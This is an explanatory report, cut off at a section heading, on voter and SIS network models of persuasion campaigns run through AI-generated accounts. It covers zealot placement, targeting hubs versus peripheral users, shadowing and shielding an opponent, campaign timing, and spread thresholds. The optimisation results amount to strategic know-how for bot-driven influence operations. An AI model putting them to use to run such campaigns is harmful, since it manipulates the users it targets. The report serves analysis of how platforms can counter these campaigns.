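# Voter and SIS models of AI-run persuasion campaigns: whether network position decides who wins undecided users, and whether changing links works better than removing content

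## What do voter and SIS models describe?

Voter models and SIS models describe mathematically how opinions spread between people in contact with one another. Both represent a population as a network in which each member holds one of a few possible opinions and changes it according to a rule. The voter model has long been studied in probability theory and statistical physics. SIS, short for susceptible-infected-susceptible, comes from epidemiology, where it describes diseases that people can catch repeatedly. Researchers have since applied voter models with stubborn members to subjects as different as market crises and US presidential elections, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

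Voter and SIS models can isolate the effect of network position, but they don't forecast how a real campaign will turn out. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, points out that the more elaborate voter models lack calibration against real social data, and suggests viewing them as "instructive theoretical games". In a model, two campaigns can be identical in everything except where they sit in the network, which almost never happens in life, so any consistent difference in the result comes from position alone. This is useful for thinking about small, committed groups, and about campaigns that work through AI-generated accounts, which cost little to create and replace.

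### Accounts and links

A model of a platform represents each account as a point and each channel of influence as an arrow, or directed link. Papers differ on which way the arrow should point. This report follows *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (Brede, Restocchi and Stein, 2018), in which a link runs from the influencing account to the account it influences. If a user follows a news page, the arrow runs from the page to the user. In some datasets, links point against the direction of influence. *Ensemble of Opinion Dynamics Models to Understand the Role of the Undecided* (Lenti and Ruffo, 2022) uses data on Facebook pages about vaccination, where a link means that one page recommends another, and influence flows mostly from the recommended page to the one recommending it.

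An account's degree is its number of links. When links have a direction, an account's out-degree is the number of accounts that see it (its audience), and its in-degree is the number of accounts it sees. A hub is an account with far more links than most.

Core and periphery describe how deeply an account sits among other well-linked accounts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) describes a pruning procedure for finding the core. The procedure removes every account with only one link and repeats this until all the remaining accounts have at least two links among themselves. It then raises the minimum to three, and so on. The accounts that last longest form the core, and those removed early form the periphery. A hub can be peripheral. If its thousand followers have no other links, the first round removes them all, and the hub with them.

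A few more terms concern the people and the campaign:

- An undecided user is a person or page with no fixed side, whom either side can win and who in some models can drift back.
- A seed is an account that holds the campaign's opinion from the start.
- A zealot influences others but never changes its own opinion, the sense the word has in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007). A campaign account is normally both seed and zealot, since its operator decides what it posts.
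- Infiltration is the extent to which real users follow, and so see, campaign accounts.

Five accounts are enough to show all this at work. Z is a campaign account. The other four are ordinary users.

| Account | Sees | Seen by |
|---|---|---|
| Z | nobody | H |
| H | Z, P, Q, R | P, Q, R |
| P | H, Q | H, Q |
| Q | H, P | H, P |
| R | H | H |

H is the hub. Pruning (ignoring the direction of the arrows) removes Z and R and leaves H, P and Q as the core. Z is peripheral because it has only one link, but that link leads directly to the hub. A campaign account's position depends on both how many accounts it reaches and which ones.

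### The voter rule

In the classic voter model, as Redner describes it, a randomly chosen account adopts the current opinion of one randomly chosen contact, and the process repeats. The chance that the chosen account switches equals the share of its contacts who hold the other opinion. If three of its four contacts disagree with it, the chance is 3/4. The classic version has two opinions and no undecided state.

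The campaign's opinion is 1 and the other opinion is 0. Z starts with opinion 1, and every other account starts with 0. Each account has a 1 in 5 chance of being picked next, and nothing happens when Z is picked.

1. Only H can change, because only H sees Z. The draw must land on H (1 in 5), and H must then copy Z and not P, Q or R (1 in 4), so the chance of a conversion is 1 in 20. Suppose it happens.
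2. R sees only H, so R will convert for certain if the draw lands on it. P and Q would each convert with probability 1/2. H is in a weak position, with three of its four contacts still on 0, and on its next turn it would revert with probability 3/4. Suppose the draw lands on R.
3. H now has two contacts on each side, and its chance of reverting has fallen to 1/2. Suppose the draw lands on Q, which copies H.
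4. P now sees only accounts that hold opinion 1, and converts at its next turn unless H or Q reverts first.

The opinion has the most difficulty spreading at the start, because the first convert is surrounded by accounts that disagree with it. In most runs, that convert will switch back at least once before the opinion takes hold. But Z never switches, and there is no zealot on the other side, so the only state in which nothing can change is the one where all five accounts hold 1.

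### The SIS rule

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues explain that in the SIS model, people catch an infection only through contact with someone who has it, but recover spontaneously. When the model is applied to opinions, users catch a view from their contacts and later lose it on their own, through boredom or forgetting.

*Bifurcation analysis of the Microscopic Markov Chain Approach to contact-based epidemic spreading* (2022) gives the usual step-by-step version of the SIS model. At each step, every user is in contact with all their neighbours. Each convinced neighbour passes the opinion on with probability β, so an unconvinced user with n convinced neighbours stays unconvinced with probability (1 − β)ⁿ and otherwise adopts the opinion. Each convinced user loses the opinion with probability μ, so a conviction lasts 1/μ steps on average.

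We can apply this to the five accounts with β = 0.4 and μ = 0.2, values that Lenti and Ruffo use in their sample runs. An account in state 0 has no opinion. Z is a zealot, so it never loses its opinion. All accounts update at the same time.

1. H has one convinced contact and catches the opinion with probability 0.4. Nobody else can. Suppose H catches it.
2. P, Q and R each have one convinced contact, so each catches it with probability 0.4. H loses it with probability 0.2, however many of its contacts are unconvinced. Suppose P and R catch it and H keeps it.
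3. Q now has two convinced contacts, H and P, and its chance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Suppose Q catches it just as H loses interest.
4. H has four convinced contacts and catches the opinion again with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87.

The voter rule and this SIS rule differ most for a user with many contacts. If H gains a hundred contacts who hold 0, Z's chance of converting H on H's turn falls from 1/4 to 1/104 under the voter rule, because H is far more likely to copy someone else. Under this SIS rule, the chance stays at 0.4. The difference arises because a user's chance of being converted depends on the share of contacts who are convinced in the voter model, but on the number who are convinced in the SIS model.

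That holds only if users contact all their neighbors at every step. Lenti and Ruffo have each page consult one contact at a time, which makes the chance β multiplied by the convinced share and brings their SIS model much closer to a voter model. The number of contacts per step also affects the epidemic threshold, the ratio of spreading rate to loss rate (β/μ) above which an opinion sustains itself without its original seeds. Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) worked out both cases in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*. When each convinced account reaches one contact per step, the threshold is 1 on every network, with or without hubs. When it reaches all of them, the threshold depends on the pattern of links, and hubs lower it. Two SIS models that differ only in the number of contacts per step can therefore give different results on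 whether hubs help an opinion survive.

### Three meanings of "undecided"

With two competing campaigns, each user can be on side A, on side B or undecided, and the modeller has to decide what the undecided state is. Lenti and Ruffo compare three answers. In the table, a, b and u are the shares of a user's contacts who are on side A, on side B and undecided. β is how strongly a side attracts undecided users, and μ is the strength of the pull back. These symbols follow Lenti and Ruffo's verbal definitions, but their printed formulas for the second and third models swap β and μ. The last column is for a user with four contacts, one on side A and three undecided, again with β = 0.4 and μ = 0.2.

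| Model | An undecided user is | Undecided to A | A to undecided | Example: won by A / drifts back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | indifferent to the debate | β × a | μ | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Three-state voter | a supporter of a centrist position | β × a | μ × u | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Bilingual | in agreement with both sides | β × (1 − b) | μ × b | 0.40 / 0 |

Undecided users are indifferent, so they have no opinion to defend or spread. Users who adopt an opinion become indifferent again at the same rate wherever they are in the network, so the network never goes long without undecided users.

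Centrists, by contrast, recruit others in the version that Vazquez, Krapivsky and Redner introduced in *Constrained Opinion Dynamics*, which has leftists, centrists and rightists. Leftists and rightists do not interact, so anyone who moves from one side to the other must pass through the centre. Without zealots, the population ends either in full agreement or as a frozen mixture of leftists and rightists with no centrists. The chance that everyone becomes a centrist equals the centrists' starting share, so if 60% start as centrists, there is a 60% chance of this and a 40% chance that no centrists remain.

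The bilingual model comes from research on competing languages, and *Ordering dynamics with two non-excluding options*, by Castelló, Eguíluz and San Miguel, gives its original form. Speakers of A become bilingual when they have neighbours who speak only B, and bilinguals drop a language they have little use for. In this model an undecided user accepts both positions, and stays undecided only where both sides are present. The example user has no contact on side B, so nothing keeps this user undecided. The user even has a 0.3 chance of moving to B, because the three undecided contacts also "speak" B. In the paper's simulations on a grid, a block of bilinguals broke up quickly, and those who remained were on the border between the A and B regions.

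Real data seldom show which meaning applies. Lenti and Ruffo count a page as neutral if it takes part in the vaccination debate without declaring a side. That could describe a centrist or someone who sees merit in both camps, but it doesn't fit indifference well. *Beyond Individual Influence* (Hołowacz and Bródka, 2026) puts users who are "unexposed, indifferent, or actively in doubt" into a single undecided state. This is convenient, but a campaign would presumably need a quite different approach for each group.

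### Opinions that can change back

In all the models so far, a convert can be lost again. Much of the research on choosing seeds uses one-way cascade models, in which a convert never changes back. Brede and colleagues consider one-way models suitable where people are locked in, for example after buying something expensive, and unsuitable where several parties keep competing for the same people. The SIS model becomes one-way when the loss rate is zero, as *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) notes.

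The difference matters a great deal to anyone thinking about removal. Suppose a platform deletes Z immediately after H has converted. In a one-way model with no loss of opinion, the deletion comes too late: H stays convinced and in time converts P, Q and R. In the SIS model the opinion may circulate for a while, but with only four accounts left and no zealot, a run of bad luck will sooner or later extinguish it. Under the voter rule the four accounts go on copying one another until they agree, and the campaign's opinion wins with probability 3/8. That figure follows from a result of Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, that an account's starting opinion counts in proportion to its degree; H has three of the eight links between the remaining users. (The simple form of the result needs links that run both ways, as these do. Serrano, Klemm and colleagues (2009), in *Conservation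 laws for voter-like models on directed networks*, derive the weights for one-way links.)

Models also differ in how many contacts it takes to convert a user. In simple contagion, which includes the voter and SIS rules above, one contact can be enough. Complex contagion requires reinforcement from several contacts. In Hołowacz and Bródka's model, for example, social pressure works only if every member of a randomly sampled panel of the user's contacts agrees.

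### Four kinds of intervention

Arguments about "taking things down" often run together measures that do different things to a network.

Content removal deletes a post, but the account keeps its audience and can post again. Neither the voter rule nor the SIS rule includes posts, so the nearest equivalent is a brief drop in one account's power to persuade.

Deleting an account or page also removes all its links. A platform may delete a whole deceptive network, meaning a coordinated set of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Users who were already convinced keep their opinions, at least at first.

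Cutting a link, as when one user unfollows another, leaves both accounts in place but stops one from seeing the other's posts. A platform can also weaken links by showing an account's posts to fewer of its followers. Cutting Z's only link works as well as a deletion, but a page with a thousand followers would still reach the other 999 after losing one link.

Suppose P sees H, who is convinced, and Q, who is not, and then gains a link to R, who is also unconvinced. Under the voter rule, the chance that P copies H on its turn falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the all-contacts SIS rule, P's chance of being convinced stays at 0.4 because unconvinced contacts have no effect, so the new link would help only if R held a rival opinion. The choice of model alone can therefore favour one intervention.

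Lenti and Ruffo simulate adding links, cutting links and removing pages, and call the last two censoring. Their models don't include posts, so the results are not evidence about deleting individual posts.

Z's operator could have aimed its one link at R instead of H. Under the voter rule, the first conversion would have been twice as likely on each draw (1 in 10 instead of 1 in 20), because R has fewer other accounts to copy. But R would have passed the opinion to only one account, while H passes it to three. Does position decide who wins the undecided users, and if so, which position? And does changing links limit such a campaign better than removing posts, pages and accounts?

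## How can a small group win undecided users in the voter model?

In the voter model, how much position matters depends on which sides have zealots, users who never change their minds. The model has no undecided state, so every other user counts as undecided here. If there are no zealots, a well-placed account can have a hundred times the chance of winning that a badly placed one has. If only one side has a zealot, that side wins from any position, and position affects only how long it takes. If both sides have zealots, neither wins outright, and position affects how users split between them.

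### When nobody is stubborn

Suppose the campaign's accounts start with opinion 1 but can change opinion like any other account, and all links run both ways. Sood and Redner showed that the chance that every account ends up with opinion 1 equals the share of all link-ends that belong to accounts starting with that opinion. An account with ten links has ten link-ends. The same result gave the campaign a 3/8 chance after Z's deletion.

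To see why, consider a single link in a network of N accounts, joining X, who holds opinion 1, to Y, who holds opinion 0.

1. The draw lands on X with probability 1/N. X then copies Y with probability 1/k, where k is X's number of links.
2. If that happens, the campaign loses all k of X's link-ends. The expected loss through this link is (1/N) × (1/k) × k, or 1/N.
3. The same calculation for Y copying X gives an expected gain of 1/N, whatever Y's number of links.

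The campaign's expected gains and losses therefore cancel on every link between people who disagree. Its share of link-ends changes at random during a run, but the average over many runs stays at the starting share. Every run ends with the campaign holding all the link-ends or none, so the fraction of runs it wins equals its starting share.

In a star network with 100 outer accounts, each outer account is linked only to the central one. The 100 links have 200 ends, and 100 of those ends are at the centre, so a seed there wins with probability 100/200, or 1/2. A seed at an outer account wins with probability 1/200. The centre does so well because the outer accounts can copy only the centre, and together they take about 100 turns for each turn the centre takes. By the time the centre first copies someone, half of the outer accounts, on average, already agree with it.

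More generally, a lone seed with k links wins with probability k/(N⟨k⟩), where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per account. If some links carry more influence than others, the seed's total link weight replaces k (*Voter models on weighted networks*, 2010).

The case for hubs depends on users choosing whom to copy. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) also analyses the "invasion process", in which the chosen account imposes its opinion on a random contact. An account's influence is then inversely proportional to its degree. On the same star, a seed at the edge would win about 1 time in 100 and a seed at the centre 1 time in 10,001, because a hundred accounts impose their opinions on the centre, while the centre can impose its own on only one of them at a time. The voter rule seems to better describe someone scrolling through a feed, and the invasion process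 someone messaging one friend at a time, so the case for hubs applies to the feed.

### When only one side is stubborn

If the campaign's account is a zealot and the other side has none, the network can settle only on opinion 1, as with Z in the five-account example. Some sequence of draws leads there from any state, and given unlimited time, such a sequence will occur. A lone zealot therefore eventually wins everyone, provided users never drop an opinion on their own. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) credits Mobilia with introducing this case in 2003.

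A zealot who eventually wins every user can take a very long time to do so. Brede and colleagues solved the case of a zealot with one link to the centre of a star. With k outer accounts, the share of users won after t rounds is roughly 1 − exp(−t/2k), where a round gives each account one turn on average. With 100 outer accounts, the zealot needs about 140 rounds to win half of the users and 460 to win 90%. With 10,000, winning half takes nearly 14,000 rounds. If users reconsidered the issue once a day, that would be 38 years, far too long for an election campaign. The process is slow because the centre has so many other contacts to copy.

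Users convert much faster if the centre itself is the zealot, as when a campaign owns the page that everyone follows. Each outer account then converts on its first turn, so about 63% have converted after one round and 99% after five. Some researchers model a zealot as a user inside the network, others as an outsider with links to chosen users. The outsider model usually fits a new campaign account better, because such an account starts without an audience of its own. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026) interpret these outsiders as social media bots in *Speaking of Opinions*.

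### When both sides have zealots

When both sides have zealots, full agreement is impossible and users keep switching opinions. The useful measure is therefore a user's long-run chance of holding opinion 1, which is the fraction of time they hold it once the starting opinions no longer matter.

A user's long-run chance of holding an opinion equals the chance that a random walk from that user reaches one of that opinion's zealots before a rival zealot. The walk moves from each account to a random contact, meaning an account it sees, and stops at the first zealot. On each turn a user copies a random contact, so the user's long-run chance of holding opinion 1 is the average of the contacts' chances, where a zealot for opinion 1 counts as 1 and a rival zealot as 0. The walk's chance of stopping at a zealot for opinion 1 is the same kind of average, because its first step goes to a random contact.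 As long as every user can reach a zealot, these equations have only one solution, so the two chances are equal.

Informally, the user copied their current opinion from a contact, who had copied it from someone else, and so on back to an account that never copied anyone. The walker retraces that chain. Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou (2022), in *Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots*, credit the result to Yildiz and colleagues.

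The five accounts from the earlier example illustrate this. Z has opinion 1 and is linked to the hub H. We now add a rival zealot with opinion 0, linked to R.

1. P and Q see only H and each other, so a walker from either must pass through H. Their chances equal H's, which we can call h.
2. R copies H half the time and the rival half the time, so R's chance is h/2.
3. H copies Z, P, Q and R equally often, so h = (1 + h + h + h/2)/4, which gives h = 2/3.

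H, P and Q each hold the campaign's opinion two thirds of the time and R holds it one third of the time, so the average across the four is 58%. If the zealots swapped places, the average would be 42%. P and Q hold Z's opinion as often as H does, although neither ever sees Z.

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) describes a closely related model, with graded opinions, as an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor, one side's zealots are held at one volt and the other's at zero, and the voltage at each user equals that user's long-run average opinion. Individual users need not settle on that average. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), Acemoglu, Como and colleagues studied a model with stubborn agents in which opinions keep fluctuating and disagreement lasts.

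### Numbers without position

In a fully mixed population, every user sees every other user, so no position is better than another. *Opinion control in complex networks* (Masuda, 2014) derives the long-run split for this case. Let x be the share of ordinary users on side 1, and let a and b be the numbers of zealots on sides 1 and 2, each divided by the number of ordinary users. Users move to side 1 at rate (1 − x)(x + a) and back at rate x(1 − x + b), and in the long run these rates are equal. Ordinary users convert one another equally often in both directions, so the x(1 − x) terms cancel, leaving a(1 − x) = bx. Side 1's share of ordinary users therefore equals its share of the zealots, x = a/(a + b).

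With z1 zealots on one side and z2 on the other, the first side's share of users is z1/(z1 + z2). Ten zealots against five win two thirds of the users, whether there are a thousand or a hundred million.

Population size does affect speed, though. The gap between the current split and the long-run one shrinks at rate a + b, so closing most of it takes roughly N/(z1 + z2) rounds, where N is the number of users. With fifteen zealots, that is 100 rounds among 1,500 users and 100,000 rounds among 1.5 million. The formula therefore gives little support to the idea that a dozen accounts could swing a country within a campaign season.

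Vendeville and colleagues proved that the same ratio holds on average in any connected network if zealots are placed at random. The network determines which zealot a walker meets first, but the two sides were assigned their positions at random, so the probability that this zealot belongs to side 1 is side 1's share of all zealots. Hubs, clusters and bottlenecks can give one side an average advantage only if someone places zealots deliberately.

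Adding zealots can also provoke opposition. In the model with a backfire effect, each new zealot turns α ordinary users into zealots for the other side. The campaign's share then can't exceed 1/(1 + α), however many zealots it adds. If every two new zealots provoke one opponent (α = 1/2), the limit is two thirds.

In real data, it is hard to separate the effect of how many zealots a party has from the effect of their position in the network. In the retweet networks studied in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025), zealots made up about 9% to 13% of accounts, and the parties with the most zealots also had the most direct influence.

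### Where the best positions are

Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2013), in *Binary Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, asked where a side should place its zealots when it knows where its rival's are. They proposed choosing positions one at a time, each time picking the one that adds most to the side's expected share. Each new zealot adds less the more the side already has, and for problems of this type, choosing step by step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. Their paper was mainly theoretical, and Masuda notes that they did not try the method on networks.

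Masuda did run such tests with a different method, and also worked out the result for a star network. If the rival zealot is linked to one outer account and the campaign's zealot is linked to the centre, a walker at the centre is equally likely to step to the campaign's zealot or to the rival's target. From that target, it goes on to the rival only half the time and otherwise returns to the centre. The walker is therefore twice as likely to reach the campaign's zealot first, so the campaign wins about two thirds of the users, almost regardless of the star's size.

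Without zealots, a seed at the centre was a hundred times as likely to succeed as one at the edge, but with zealots the side at the centre does only twice as well as the side at the edge. A zealot at the edge can try again whenever it fails, which makes up for most of the disadvantage.

The sides can also differ in strength. In Masuda's model, a user is ten times as likely to copy a zealot of strength 10 as an ordinary contact. The next table applies his formulas to a very large star network, with a rival of strength 1 on one outer account.

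| Campaign's strength | Share won from the centre | Share won from the rival's own target | Share won from another outer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 9% | 15% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 91% | 65% |

The centre is the best position in every row. Hubs have a smaller advantage on less extreme networks. Masuda gave each side ten targets and chose the rival's at random. The study compared two strategies for the campaign, which were to take the ten accounts with the most links or to improve a random selection through tens of thousands of trial swaps. If both sides chose at random, each would get 50% on average.

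| Network | Users | Links | Hubs, strength 1 | Optimised, strength 1 | Hubs, strength 10 | Optimised, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with hubs | 200 | two-way | 57% | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| Coauthors in network science | 379 | two-way | 58% | 60% | 69% | 74% |
| University email | 1,133 | two-way | 57% | 57% | 67% | 68% |
| Students' online network | 1,294 | one-way | 68% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

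Good placement adds seven to ten percentage points when links run both ways and zealots are no more persuasive than anyone else. Picking hubs achieves most of that gain, although in the coauthor network several accounts with few links were better single targets than the largest hub. The small differences in the table mean little because each comparison uses only one random set of rival targets.

In the students' network, by contrast, choosing the accounts with the largest audiences gave the campaign 68%, while optimising the choice gave it 90%. Masuda concludes that audience size is a poor guide to an account's value in one-way networks. This is probably because, with two-way links, everyone a hub influences also influences the hub, whereas with one-way links an account can have many followers but follow few others. An account that thousands follow but that follows only three others is both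 influential and easy to win. Even a large audience may be worth little if each follower also follows hundreds of other accounts. This network is probably the more relevant case, because platforms built on following have one-way links, but it is only one example and has fewer than 1,300 users. Masuda also assumes that the campaign knows the whole network and that the rival never responds.

### When users with few links are better targets

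A short deadline can make accounts with few links better targets than hubs. Brede and colleagues simulated networks of 100 accounts in which each side targeted ten, and the rival chose its ten at random. With a deadline of one round, the best targets were the accounts with the fewest links. With five rounds they were accounts with a moderate number of links, and with thirty rounds they were almost all hubs. Campaigns optimised for the long run lost ground at first, because the rival was winning over easily persuaded users while the hubs had yet to convert.

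How short the deadline must be for targets with few links to be the better choice depends on the network. Brede and colleagues conclude from their star calculation that such targets are better when the deadline is well below 2k rounds. On the star itself, the advantage disappears much sooner. Solving their equations for a lone zealot and 100 outer accounts gives an average of 0.36 converts after one round if the zealot links to an outer account, against 0.29 if it links to the centre. After two rounds, linking to the centre gives more converts, 0.76 against 0.63. The centre rarely converts so early, but when it does, the outer accounts follow almost at once.

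Misunderstanding also favours users with few links. In Brede, Restocchi and Stein's *Transmission errors and influence maximization in the voter model*, a user who copies a contact picks up the opposite opinion by mistake with probability q. The simulations used networks of 1,000 users, ten targets and no rival. At q = 0.01 the best targets were all hubs, but at q = 0.25 almost all of them were users with the fewest links. Each step of copying multiplies an opinion's lead over an even split by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.25 the lead halves with every step, so a sixteenth is left after four steps. Hubs are useful for passing an opinion on to many others, which helps little if the opinion is garbled on the way. Users with few contacts then make better targets because they copy the zealot more often.

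### Shadowing and shielding an opponent

The best position also depends on where the opponent is. In the star table, a campaign with ten times the rival's strength wins 91% by targeting the same outer account as the rival, but only 65% by targeting a different one. A campaign with a tenth of the rival's strength does better on a different account, winning 15% rather than 9%. All of the rival's influence enters the network through the account it targets, and a campaign can outweigh that influence there only if it is stronger.

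*Shadowing and shielding* (Romero Moreno, Chakraborty and Brede, 2021) defines "shadowing" as targeting the same users as the opponent. "Shielding" means targeting those users' direct contacts, which makes it harder for the opponent's opinion to spread further. In the random walk, shielding gives a walker heading towards the opponent a chance to end at the campaign's zealot first.

Their campaigns have continuous budgets, so each side can divide its influence among all users in any amounts. In one experiment on the university email network, the two sides had equal budgets and the opponent put all its influence on 16 random users. The best reply gave small, nearly equal amounts to 1,013 of the 1,133 users and nothing to nine. The other 111 received more than average, and most were contacts of the opponent's targets. The targets received either a great deal or nothing. A campaign with a much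 smaller budget did best by avoiding the opponent's targets and usually their contacts too.

Whether an account was a hub explained much less of the best strategy in flexible targeting than in all-or-nothing targeting. Part of hubs' apparent value may come from shielding, since an account with many links is more likely to be next to one of the opponent's targets. *Shadowing and shielding* reports that flexible targeting brought a modest benefit, with vote shares 5% to 10% higher than under the best all-or-nothing placement, as long as the opponent had fewer than about 100 targets.

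When both sides can adapt, they end up targeting everyone equally. This is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of fixed plans in which neither side can gain by changing its own.

If one side spends unevenly across users, the other side can win more of them. In the approximation that Romero Moreno and colleagues derive for small budgets, a side that replies optimally wins a share of users equal to its share of the combined budget, plus a bonus. The bonus grows with the square of the opponent's departures from equal targeting and is zero if the opponent targets all users equally.

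If the opponent spends equally on every user, the campaign gains nothing by spending unequally. Extra influence on one user has diminishing returns, because the more often that user already agrees with the campaign, the more of the effort is wasted. Moving some of that effort to a user who agrees less often would win more.

At that point the split depends only on the budgets, not on network position. A side with twice the other's budget wins two thirds of the users, as it would in a fully mixed population. This requires both sides to be able to reach every user and divide their effort finely. A campaign with ten accounts that have one link each can do neither, so its choice of targets still matters.

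### When to spend

The group's remaining choice is when to campaign. *Competitive Influence Maximization in Voter Dynamics* (Cai, Gerding and Brede, 2025) gives each side a fixed total budget and counts opinions on a set final day. A campaign that starts later can use more of its budget each day, so in a 30-day contest, starting after day 20 triples its daily strength. But its influence then has less time to spread. Starting early gives it more time, but the opponent may win back many of the users by the final day.

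Against an opponent who spends at a constant rate, the best plan was to wait and concentrate the budget towards the end. The best starting time was later on networks with pronounced hubs than on more even networks if the contest was short, and earlier if it was long. When both sides chose their starting times, the side with the larger budget usually started first to build a lead, while the other waited.

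Cai and colleagues also let the campaign choose a separate start time and budget for each user. This helped only slightly when the campaign's total budget was at least as large as its opponent's. A poorer campaign gained considerably, mainly by concentrating on users with few links. A rich campaign spent more on users who were hard to influence and started on them earlier, while a poor campaign did better to leave them until last or spend little on them.

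Waiting is a good plan only if users are as easy to persuade on the last day as on the first. Hunter and Zaman, in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018), argue that models should let people grow more stubborn with time. If people do become more stubborn, many will have settled on an opinion before a late campaign reaches them.

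## What changes when opinions fade or need several sources?

In the voter model, a lone zealot with no opponent eventually wins everyone. That result assumes that users never drop an opinion on their own and that one contact is enough to convert them. If opinions fade, a campaign can run forever and still hold only a small share of users. If users need to hear an opinion from several contacts, a small campaign may win almost nobody.

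### When a fading opinion survives

The SIS model describes fading, and its threshold is easiest to derive in a fully mixed population. Let i be the share of users who hold the opinion, μ the rate at which each of them loses it, and β the rate at which each would convert others if everyone else were undecided. Only a share 1 − i is still undecided, so

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − μi.

While i is small, the right-hand side is roughly (β − μ)i, so the opinion dies out if β/μ is below the threshold of 1. Above the threshold, it grows until gains and losses balance at i = 1 − μ/β. If β is twice μ, half of all users hold the opinion at that point.

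On a network, β is the rate along each link. If every user has k links, each convinced user has k chances to pass the opinion on, and the threshold falls to 1/k. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, tested this on simulated networks in which users had similar numbers of links, averaging six. The measured threshold was 0.164, compared with a predicted 0.167.

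The analysis also covers networks where some users have far more links than others, treating all accounts with the same number of links alike. Let c be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to a convinced account.

1. An undecided account with k links catches the opinion at rate βkc, and a convinced one loses it at rate μ. While the opinion is rare, the convinced share of accounts with k links is therefore about (β/μ)kc.
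2. A random link is more likely to lead to an account with many links, in proportion to k. To find c, we weight each account's chance of being convinced by its number of links, which gives c = (β/μ)c⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Here ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared number.
3. The opinion holds its own only if (β/μ)⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is at least 1, so the threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give this general formula for networks whose links are otherwise random. It squares each account's number of links, so hubs count heavily. A hub is more likely than other accounts to adopt the opinion and can then pass it to more people.

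Suppose 9,900 accounts have 10 links each and 100 hubs have 200 each. The mean number of links is 11.9 and the mean square is 499, so the threshold for β/μ is 0.024. If all 10,000 accounts had 11.9 links, it would be 0.084. Making 1% of accounts hubs therefore cuts the threshold by a factor of 3.5, and an opinion with β/μ = 0.05 would survive on the network with hubs but not on the network without them.

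In some idealised networks, the mean square grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold shrinks towards zero. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold in simulations of such networks with up to 8.5 million accounts. But by their approximate formula, the opinion persists among only 0.25% of accounts when β/μ = 0.05. They were studying computer viruses, which survived for months at very low levels.

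### A threshold for any pattern of links

Unlike the formula with squares, a more general version accounts for who is linked to whom. It uses the link matrix, a table with a row and a column for every account and a 1 wherever two accounts are linked. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the factor by which the number of routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. The threshold is approximately 1/Λ.

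On a star with 100 outer accounts, a route from the centre can go out and back in 100 ways. Two steps multiply the number of routes by 100, so one step multiplies it by 10 on average, which makes Λ 10 and the threshold about 0.1. The opinion persists because the centre convinces outer accounts that later convince the centre again. Λ can't exceed the largest number of links any account has (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025), so a network without hubs can't have a very low threshold.

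*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) points out that 1/Λ is only a lower bound on the threshold, so the true threshold may be higher. Below 1/Λ, the opinion certainly dies out quickly. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues quote an upper limit of (ln N + 1)/(1 − Λβ/μ) on the expected time until the last user drops the opinion, measured in units of the average time a conviction lasts. For a million users, when β/μ is half of 1/Λ, that is at most 30 such lifetimes, even if everyone was convinced at the start.

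The lower bound also holds for one-way links. If 100 users follow a page that follows nobody, and they don't follow one another, no route leads back to its starting point. Λ is then zero, so the opinion can't sustain itself at any spreading rate. A large audience lowers the threshold only if the opinion can return to the hub. Similarly, in the voter model on one-way networks, audience size was a poor guide to an account's value.

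### What permanent seeds add

So far nobody has been a zealot. Permanent seeds that reach all users equally add a constant source of conversions, h:

di/dt = (βi + h)(1 − i) − μi.

Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010) introduced a model of this form in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, but their constant term represented people who adopt a behaviour spontaneously. They fitted it to obesity data from a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. People became obese at a rate of 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact, and stopped being obese at 4% a year. Most new cases of obesity did not come from contacts.

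A constant source keeps the opinion from vanishing, even below the original threshold. If the source stops, that threshold again determines whether the opinion survives. The table sets μ = 1, so one unit of time is the average time a conviction lasts.

| β | Share convinced, h = 0.05 | Share convinced, h = 0.1 | Six lifetimes after seeds with h = 0.05 go | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 14.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
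| 1 | 20% | 27% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% | 50% | 50% |

At β = 0.5, the campaign holds 8.4% of users while its seed accounts are active. It would hold 4.8% if users didn't spread the opinion to each other, so that spread nearly doubles the campaign's direct effect. Doubling the seed accounts' strength raises the share to 14.8%. If the seed accounts become inactive, almost nothing remains of the campaign's share after six opinion lifetimes.

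At β = 2, users sustain the opinion among themselves. Half of the population would be convinced even without the seeds' continued influence. The seeds add only two percentage points to that, and doubling their strength adds two more, so they matter little once the opinion has started to spread. The same campaign can therefore depend on its accounts or hardly need them, and a count of convinced users at one moment won't always show which.

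### Why fast fading makes position less valuable

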